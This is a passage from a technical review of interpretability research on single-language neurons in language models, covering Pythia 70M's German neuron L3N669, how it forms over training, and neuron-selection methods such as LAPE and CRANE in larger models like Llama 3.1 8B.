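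L3N669 improved quickly at first and then slowly. If its errors were split evenly between the two languages, an F1 of 0.9 at step 3,000 means about 400 mistakes on the 4,000 test values, and an F1 of 0.97 at step 20,000 means about 120. The slow phase removed more than two-thirds of the mistakes left after the fast phase. This pattern may explain why Quirke and colleagues described the neuron differently in two versions of their study. Their workshop abstract says that the neuron itself formed gradually, while the full paper says that the model mostly learned it in the early jump.

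The model came to rely on the neuron much later. Ablating the neuron increased the loss on German text by 0.4 percent at step 10,000 and by at least 10 percent at step 90,000. On the 189 trigrams that depend on the neuron in the finished model, ablation made almost no difference before checkpoint 30. The model had learned nearly all of these trigrams around checkpoint 10 and could at first complete them without the neuron.

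This makes it hard to see why such an accurate detector formed so early. Training strengthens a neuron only as far as that lowers the loss, and a neuron that lowers the loss on a rare language by 0.4 percent has very little effect on the overall loss. Quirke and colleagues argue that L3N669 had its own function from the start, making common German tokens more likely. But unless later layers were compensating for the neuron's removal, that function cannot have lowered the loss much at step 10,000. The neuron may instead have begun as one of many that happened to respond to German.

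### The detectors that disappeared

L3N669 was at first one of many language neurons. At some point in training, 229 neurons, or about one in 54 of the model's MLP neurons, reached an F1 of 0.85. Testing thousands of neurons at many checkpoints would not produce these scores by chance, because with 4,000 test values an accuracy of 85 percent has a sampling error of only about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the neurons were accurate only briefly. Their F1 scores dropped steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15 (steps 512 and 5,000), and Quirke and colleagues say that the model quickly repurposed them.

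Most of these neurons had no noticeable effect on loss when ablated, but the test could have missed an effect in two ways. Quirke and colleagues measured the loss only at every tenth checkpoint, so they have no measurements between step 512 and step 10,000, the period when most of the detectors lost their accuracy. They also removed the neurons one at a time. If 200 neurons carry the same signal, the other 199 still carry it after one is removed. Ablating them all together at step 1,000 would be a much better test of whether the model used them early in training.

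Such redundancy is a less convincing explanation for L3N669's small effect at step 10,000, because most of the other detectors had gone by then.

Quirke and colleagues compare the group with neurons that Ranadive and colleagues described in 2023 in residual networks trained to classify images. Like transformers, residual networks add each layer's output to a running sum. Early in training, the image classifiers formed neurons that fired on images of one class, but later unlearned them. Setting single neurons to zero showed that their importance also grew early and then faded.

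Neurons in Pythia 70M and in the image networks show a similar pattern of learning and unlearning, but their importance changes differently. In the image networks, selectivity and importance rose and fell together. In Pythia 70M, most of the German detectors appeared and disappeared without any measured importance, and L3N669 became important only after it had become selective. The categories also have different roles, since an image network has to output the class of an image, whereas a language model uses the fact that a text is German only to help predict the next token.

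Quirke and colleagues do not know why so many detectors form. This may be because the model has learned little else by then. A model that has learned only how common each word is would predict text much better if it used the word frequencies of the right language. Language might then account for much of the variation in the residual stream, and any neuron whose input weights pointed partly along the direction that encodes language would separate German from English. Features learned later would also affect these neurons and blur the separation. Many of the early detectors might also have responded to any language other than English, which the German–English test cannot rule out.

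Researchers could test this explanation on the released checkpoints. If it is right, the share of the residual stream's variation that lies along the difference between German and English should be high around step 512 and much lower by step 5,000. If the share stayed high while the detectors disappeared, they must have disappeared for some other reason.

### Language information in multilingual models

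During training, some layers of a multilingual model also become worse at separating languages. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied checkpoints of BLOOM-560M. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression to identify a sentence's language from the vector at one random token. At step 1,000, this worked well in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57 percent. Across the later layers, it rose up to layer 5, fell until layer 14, and recovered to its earlier level by the last layers.

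Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this as compression. In their view, the model first represents each language separately, then saves space by sharing representations across languages in the middle layers. They think the last layers retain information about the language because the model has to produce words in it. As supporting evidence, they scored how well individual MLP neurons predicted each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", in each language, and found that the scores became more alike across languages over training. However, those neurons respond to concepts, and the result about language comes from whole layers rather than single neurons.

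Treating this as the same event as the loss of Pythia's German detectors would be a mistake. In BLOOM-560M, the language of a text remained easy to identify from every layer between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and average accuracy fell only after step 100,000. The methods also differ. A probe on a whole layer can combine hundreds of weak signals, so it could keep identifying German long after most single neurons had stopped.

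The high accuracy at step 1,000 may not reflect much learning. Attention heads with nearly untrained weights spread their attention widely, so each token's vector contains roughly an average of the tokens before it. That average is good evidence of the text's language, and trained heads that attend to particular tokens would partly remove it. Running the same probe on an untrained model would show how much of the early accuracy does not depend on training. The same effect could help explain the German detectors in Pythia 70M.

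Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a different kind of rise and fall in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained mostly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the output of the model's twelfth layer at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90 percent of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

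At the earliest checkpoints, most features were mixed and fired on seemingly random tokens. Towards the middle of training, more features were specific to one language. Later the share of mixed features rose again, but many of them now responded to the same kind of content across languages, such as passages that define a term.

A feature specific to one language does not necessarily detect that language. At step 10,000, for instance, one English feature fired on the word "known", which makes it a word detector. Because Inaba and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each checkpoint, they could not follow an individual feature through training the way Quirke and colleagues followed L3N669. Their result describes how a model divides its features between languages, not when it learns to tell the languages apart.

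### Second-order circuits

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Quirke and colleagues use the term second-order circuit for one whose parts exist before the circuit does. The workshop abstract calls this a hierarchical feature. Pythia 70M learned to detect German and to complete German trigrams at about the same time, and each ability worked separately. The trigram detectors came to require the German neuron only later.

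The connection brought no visible benefit. The trigrams' normal loss barely changed while their dependence on L3N669 grew from almost nothing to more than 100 percent of that loss. The invented detector for "Vor" and "sch" shows how training could build a connection that does not reduce the loss. A version halfway between the ungated and gated ones would have a bias of −2 and give L3N669 a weight of 0.4. The table gives the loss on "lag", first when the detector receives L3N669's normal German value and then when it receives the English value.

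| Version of the detector | Activation, normal | Activation, English value | Loss, normal | Loss, English value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Halfway | 1.95 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.06 |
| Gated | 1.95 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 1.42 |

All three versions predict "lag" equally well in ordinary German. Training can therefore move from one to another without making these predictions worse, and even a slight advantage for the gated version on other text would push training towards it. Reduced interference, which Quirke and colleagues suspect, would be such an advantage.

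The way Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams probably exaggerates the rise. They selected trigrams that depended on the neuron, presumably in the finished model. A group chosen for high values at the end will tend to have had lower values earlier, even if the average trigram did not change. The growth from 0.4 to more than 10 percent on German text in general is better evidence, because nobody chose that text for how much it depended on L3N669. Choosing a second set of trigrams at checkpoint 50 and tracking them through earlier and later checkpoints would show how much of the steep rise comes from selection.

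### Sudden steps or gradual change

The two parts join gradually, which fits poorly with a popular view of how models acquire abilities. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model of neural scaling, in which every ability consists of separate parts and a network learns each part suddenly. In their account, an ability seems to improve smoothly because the network learns its parts at different times.

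That explanation might also apply here, because the published curves summarise all 189 trigrams together. If each trigram came to depend on the German neuron suddenly, but at a different time, the summary would still rise smoothly. Plotting each trigram separately would help show whether this happened, although a trigram's detector is probably spread over several neurons and could itself change in several steps.

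Whether a change counts as sudden also depends on whether training time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. The early detectors lost their accuracy between steps 512 and 5,000, while L3N669's importance grew from 0.4 to over 10 percent between steps 10,000 and 90,000. The first change took about 4,500 steps and the second took 80,000, but on a logarithmic axis they would be about equally wide, because the step count grew about tenfold during the first and ninefold during the second.

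The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls during training, but this accounts for only a little of the difference in steps. In the schedule Biderman and colleagues describe, the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, and at step 90,000 it is still about 37 percent of the peak.

The fact that the loss did not fall is a bigger problem for the quantization model than the slow pace, because the model is meant to explain how a network gets better at predicting, and joining these two parts did not noticeably improve the predictions in question. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that rearrange a network's internal workings may follow different rules from circuits that directly lower the loss. They do not claim to have refuted Michaud and colleagues, which seems right because their result is about one neuron.

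### Learning-rate warm-up and the early jump

The early jump, which fits the quantization model better, may partly result from the training schedule. Pythia's training began with a linear warm-up, in which the learning rate rose steadily from near zero to its peak, 0.001 for the 70M model. Quirke and colleagues think this might partly explain why so many abilities appeared together around checkpoint 10.

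Many abilities could become possible at about the same time simply because the weights are finally moving fast enough. If the learning rate grows in proportion to the number of steps during warm-up, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far grows with the square of that number. This sum grows 64-fold between checkpoint 7 (step 64) and checkpoint 10 (step 512), provided that the warm-up lasts that long. The weights have therefore had little chance to move at the earlier checkpoints.

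The spacing of the checkpoints makes the jump look more sudden. An ability that improved at a constant rate from the start of training to step 5,000 would be about 5 percent complete at checkpoint 9, 20 percent at checkpoint 11, 60 percent at checkpoint 13 and fully complete at checkpoint 15. On a plot that gives all 154 checkpoints equal width, this steady improvement would look like an abrupt rise. The real jump may well have been sharper than this, but its shape on such a plot is weak evidence of that.

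The simplest test would be to train the model again with a longer warm-up and see whether the jump moved. More frequent checkpoints would also help, and Dahiya (2026), in *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, provides them for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model retrained with a new random seed. The checkpoints come every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000, so there are nine between steps 512 and 1,000, where EleutherAI saved none. Counting the German detectors in each would show whether the group appears all at once or builds up over hundreds of steps.

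At step 1,000, the loss of Dahiya's model on held-out text differed from the original model's by 0.287, but from step 2,000 onwards the difference stayed within 0.056. The timing of the early improvement may therefore vary between runs that later reach similar losses. This variation could come from the seed or from small differences in the training set-up.

### How much might repeat in other runs

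Language models learn to predict text in much the same broad order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with simple word statistics. At first, the models' probabilities for English words matched overall word frequencies most closely. They then moved towards the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-word ones, and so on up to five. This happened in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, over several random seeds, and in two architectures that are not transformers. Among 18 models that the researchers trained themselves, the predictions of any two correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

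L3N669 fits the start of this sequence well, since its direct effect is to favour words common in German. The German trigrams fit less well, because the model learned them during the general jump and not in a separate phase afterwards. But Quirke and colleagues kept only trigrams that the model predicts with low loss, which are probably among the easiest to learn. A short delay could also have been missed between the checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

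Michaelov and colleagues measured only the models' predictions, and two models can make the same predictions with different neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) suggests that even within a single model, the most important neurons change during training. The study ranks MLP neurons by importance in OLMoE and OpenMoE, two models that have several MLPs in each layer and send each token to only a few of them. The median correlation between rankings at neighbouring checkpoints was 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE, but between the first and last checkpoints it was only 0.34 and 0.45.

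Changes in token routing do not fully explain the changes in ranking. The study identified intervals in which the ranking changed although the routing hardly did, and in OLMoE 209 of 240 such intervals showed the same pattern on fresh text. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on code, in which behaviour settles while the neurons responsible continue to change. Given these results, it is not surprising that L3N669 became important late in training, but they do not explain why it kept its role as a German detector while most of the others lost theirs.

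Other specialised neurons also form early and stay specialised. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied neurons they call Wasserstein neurons. For each neuron, they collected the values that enter its activation function and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measured how far the distribution of these values was from a bell curve using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. They selected the 1 percent of neurons with the largest distances in the second MLP of each fully trained Pythia model and traced them back through training.

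The scores rose sharply within about 25,000 steps, or 50 billion tokens. The neurons' weights changed more than average at first and less than average later. L3N669 reached its best F1 at a similar point, about step 20,000, although the two measures have little else in common.

Kong and colleagues found a parallel to the growing effect of ablation. Setting these neurons' negative inputs to zero, which removes signals that GELU would otherwise let through, did more damage at later checkpoints. They report that the damage grew as the neurons took on their unusual distributions, whereas L3N669's effect grew mostly after it had finished improving as a detector. Some of the rise also comes from tracing back the neurons with the highest final scores, as it does from choosing the trigrams by their final dependence.

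*TopK Language Models* (2025), like the German study, follows a single unit through training. The model is a transformer that keeps only the largest entries of its hidden vectors, and the unit is an entry of the hidden vector rather than an MLP neuron. It gradually became selective for one concept. The paper presents this as an illustration, so it shows that a unit can specialise gradually but not how common this is.

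The direct evidence for L3N669's history comes from one neuron in one training run. Researchers could repeat the experiment on nine other versions of Pythia 70M, trained with different random seeds, which are among the models that Michaelov and colleagues analysed. They would have to find the best German detector in each model, then measure its F1 and ablation effect at every checkpoint. If the neuron detected German well before the model relied on it in most of the ten runs, the delay would probably be a general feature of training at this size. The experiment would also show whether models always end up relying on a single German detector, or whether some rely on several, so that ablating any one of them does little harm.

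## Whether single language neurons matter in larger models

Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues did not test why. They offered two explanations for a related change, in how many neurons a probe needs to detect a feature, and both could also explain this difference.

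### Why one neuron might matter less

Researchers trained probes on between one and 256 neurons in seven Pythia models. In larger models, fewer neurons were enough to detect programming languages and facts about people. The number needed to detect parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size, and the smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest features of the text.

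One explanation is that larger models learn more and rarer features. In the quantization model, networks learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger networks get further down the list. On this view, some context features get their own neuron only in models above a certain size.

The other explanation is neuron splitting. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online shouting. A neuron that detects French could split similarly, although Gurnee and colleagues give no example involving a language.

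Redundancy, with several neurons carrying the same signal, is a third possibility. The three explanations predict different results from ablation:

| Explanation | Removing one neuron | Removing the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| More and rarer features, with the language neuron unchanged | A large rise in loss throughout the language | Little more than removing the one neuron |
| Splitting | A large rise on a small part of the text | Roughly the sum of the separate rises |
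| Redundancy | A small rise everywhere | Much more than the sum of the separate rises |

Extra features therefore explain the fall to 0.2 percent only if they also give the model other ways to predict French. For instance, a model that has learned many long French phrases may no longer need a separate signal that the text is French.

Splitting can account for the measured rise in loss. If 40 neurons each handled a fortieth of French text, and removing one raised the loss on its share by 8 percent, the average rise would be 0.2 percent. But the neurons would have to divide up the parliamentary debates themselves, perhaps by grammar or subject. If the larger model had one neuron for parliamentary French and others for recipes and novels, the probe would have picked the parliamentary one, and removing it would still have raised the loss on the test passages a lot.

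The average loss over French passages can't distinguish splitting from redundancy. The loss on each token would help, since splitting should cause a few large rises and redundancy many small ones. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest training a probe to predict a coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few finer neurons' activations. Such a probe could work across model sizes, predicting the activation of the French neuron in Pythia 70M from neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

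### Language-linked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues looked for language neurons in a larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the answer:

score = a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, and m is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. The derivative comes from a version of the model with linear approximations in place of the nonlinear steps.

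Hundreds of neurons had scores that strongly indicated the language of the prompt. The top Arabic one, neuron 4787 in layer 31, averaged 9.42 percent on the Arabic prompts and 0.01 percent on the others. These percentages are attribution scores, apparently expressed as shares of m. They don't show how often the neuron fires or how much the loss would rise without it. A neuron that raised every logit in the vocabulary equally would get a high score without changing any prediction.

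The top Hindi neuron scored even higher, at 24.13 percent, while the top German one scored 4.54 percent. All three are in the model's last layer, so they can only affect the output directly and can't unlock phrases in later layers as L3N669 does.

Each language had only six nearly identical prompts, so a neuron that responds to a single word can also look language-specific. One neuron that separated English perfectly from the other eight languages has the automatic description "tokens corresponding to 'Answer'", and every English prompt ended with "Answer:". A neuron that separated German perfectly responds to "Ant", presumably the start of "Antwort", the German word for "answer". Both neurons are in layer 0. Some of the hundreds of language-linked neurons therefore probably detect single words.

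Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls the output language by itself. They do not report removing the Arabic or Hindi neuron alone, so this result doesn't show how much one neuron contributes to the loss. Single neurons can be decisive in this model on a different task. For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples.

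A single direction in the model's activations may still control the output language, even if no single neuron does. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) cites work from the same year in which changing one sparse autoencoder feature switched a model's output language with high accuracy.

### Selecting neurons by activation entropy

Most recent studies of larger models select a group of neurons for each language and then change them all together. The usual selection method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let r(k) be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's activation is above zero, and let p(k) be r(k) divided by the sum of these shares over all languages. Then

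LAPE = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

A low value means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. With seven languages, a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron active on 70 percent of German tokens and 5 percent of tokens in each other language scores 1.15.

The formula scores some neurons oddly. A neuron active on 7 percent of German tokens and 0.5 percent of tokens in each other language also scores 1.15, because only the proportions count. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore discard neurons that are rarely active in every language. A neuron active on half of all Chinese and Japanese tokens and on no others scores 0.69, so it ranks as more specific than the German one. A neuron that is always above zero but ten times stronger in German gets the least specific score possible.

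The neurons themselves are also different in these models. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU, and g and u are separate lists of input weights. LAPE normally uses only the first factor, the gate. But the residual stream receives the product, which is positive about half the time in every language, so LAPE works much worse on it.

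Among the lowest-scoring 1 percent of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 284 German neurons, 269 French, 681 Chinese and 61 English. The groups overlap. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each group.

Even whole groups of neurons control the output language only some of the time. Gurgurov and colleagues asked simple questions in 21 languages while suppressing the neurons for the language of the question and boosting those for another. The model answered in the intended language 42 percent of the time with the 1 percent selection and 55 percent of the time with a 5 percent selection, which contains thousands of neurons for some languages. When they suppressed the English neurons, the model still gave some answers in English.

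### Selecting neurons by their contribution

A neuron can be active mainly in Vietnamese without the model needing it for Vietnamese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore defines a group of neurons as specific to a language if removing the group harms the model's performance in that language more than in others. Most of the German detectors in Pythia 70M would fail this test if they were removed one at a time.

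CRANE traces each prediction backwards through the network to estimate how relevant each neuron was, then picks neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in one language. It then sets the whole selected group to zero and measures the damage, instead of testing every neuron separately. Le and Li did this in Llama 2 7B, with multiple-choice tests in three languages. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25 on each test.

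| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Vietnamese group chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Vietnamese group chosen by CRANE | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random group of the same size | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the LAPE group did almost no damage, while removing the CRANE group wiped out the model's ability to do the Vietnamese test. But the CRANE damage was not very selective, as the model's margin over guessing also fell by about half in English and by two-thirds in Chinese. CRANE's Chinese group failed altogether, since removing it lowered the Chinese score less (to 33.1) than removing random neurons did (to 31.7).

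Kurtosis is also an odd criterion for finding the kind of neuron this literature began with. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when rare, extreme values dominate. A neuron with a relevance of 1 in one sample out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 in half the samples and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. A neuron like L3N669, which is active through nearly all German text, might contribute steadily and so be left out of every CRANE group.

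### Neurons that serve several languages

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a study from September, compares the full range of a neuron's gate activations in each language instead of just counting the positive ones. For two languages with activation densities p and q, the overlap is

S = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into the two sets whose distributions overlap least, and calls the smaller set the neuron's languages. It keeps the neurons with the least overlap.

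In Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language. The largest group, with 232 neurons, was associated with Chinese and Japanese. Patching all 232 to their average activation in the other five languages raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by 1.24 and on Japanese by 0.92. A rise of 1.24 cuts the probability of the correct token to about 29 percent of what it was. On a second set of texts, the loss rose by 1.12 for Chinese and 0.89 for Japanese. Patching the few neurons associated only with Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia by just 0.01.

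The 93.3 percent figure depends on which languages were compared. There were seven, not including German, and Japanese was the only one that shares characters with Chinese. Many of the 232 neurons would have counted as purely Chinese if Japanese had been left out. Adding Italian and Portuguese might have made more of the French and Spanish neurons count as shared. In the actual comparison, most of the other languages had more neurons of their own than shared ones.

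The Chinese–Japanese group also fits Verma and colleagues' finding that language-associated neurons depend heavily on script. Some of the 232 neurons may simply detect Chinese characters.

Counting positive activations causes a different problem for English. Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons that the study identified have a negative average gate activation on English text, so LAPE would treat them as inactive. But they still mattered in an experiment on switching the model from English to another language. Changing these neurons along with those of the target language worked 75 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when using the 61 English neurons that LAPE selects. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that are "on" in one language, a method that would miss many of these.

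### One neuron and a group of neurons

The rise of 1.24 and the 10 percent rise from ablating L3N669 are not comparable, so they do not show that language neurons matter more in larger models. The 1.24 is an absolute change in loss from 232 neurons, while the 10 percent is a relative change from one.

Dividing the total damage by 232 gives an average of about 0.005 per neuron, but this doesn't show how much any single neuron matters. The total would be the same if ten neurons accounted for most of the damage, or if the neurons were so redundant that removing any one of them would do nothing.

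The damage from ablating the group depends on which neurons change. This answers one objection to ablation, that pushing neurons to unusual values will damage any model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reports a control in which the researchers moved the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the neurons selected for a single language.

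Other group ablations give mixed results. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. Neurons whose removal harmed only one language were hard to find for some languages, including C# and Java, which resemble several others. In CodeLlama 7B, only English had a clearly effective group of neurons. These results are less clear-cut than the Go neuron in Pythia 1B would suggest, though this may be partly due to LAPE.

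Groups of neurons identified as language neurons may also include neurons for something else, such as culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) removed groups of neurons associated with languages and with cultures from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the damage from removing all the culture neurons. A study that compared German web pages with Japanese ones could easily misclassify some of these as German language neurons.

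*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified as few as three critical neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model, so even a large model can evidently depend on very few neurons. These neurons were critical to the model's language ability in general rather than to any one language.

### Whether the same neurons appear in other training runs

There would be little reason to expect a language neuron in a larger model if it were an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested how often individual neurons recur across five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained from different random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly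 rotating the activations in a layer, which shows how much similarity would remain if individual neurons were no more special than other directions in the layer's activation space.

A neuron counted as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) were universal, compared with 4.16 percent in GPT-2 Small and 1.26 percent in Pythia 160M. Universal neurons tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. One of them is active throughout medical text, so at least one context neuron recurs across models. That makes it more plausible that language neurons do too, although GPT-2 is a poor model for testing this because it was trained on English text.

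The test could also miss a language neuron if different runs divide the language among neurons differently. Suppose one model has a neuron that fires on all German text, and another has n neurons that each fire on a separate nth of it. If German is rare, the first neuron's correlation with each of the others is about 1/√n. With four neurons the correlation is about 0.5, which after the subtraction is too low for the German neuron to count as universal, even though both models detect German.

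In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in GPT-2 Small at three points in training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7 to 5.7 percent, and more than 80 percent of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others, which reportedly made little difference. That would mean GPT-2 Small can do without about 94 percent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without a replication.

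### The missing test

A brief search found no study that repeats the one-neuron language test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest results are for groups of neurons in models such as Gemma 3 12B and SmolLM3 3B, both from 2025.

The test would not need much compute. A researcher could use a one-neuron probe to find the best German neuron in SmolLM3 3B, fix it at its average activation in other languages, and measure the loss on each token of German text. Also removing the next best neurons, one by one, would show whether the damage adds up, as splitting predicts, or stays small until most of the group is removed, as redundancy predicts. Because of the gating, the researcher would have to specify whether "neuron" means the gate or the product, and ideally test both.

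In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to carry over to frontier models such as GPT-4. Only the companies that train such models can check this by ablation, which requires access to a model's internal activations.
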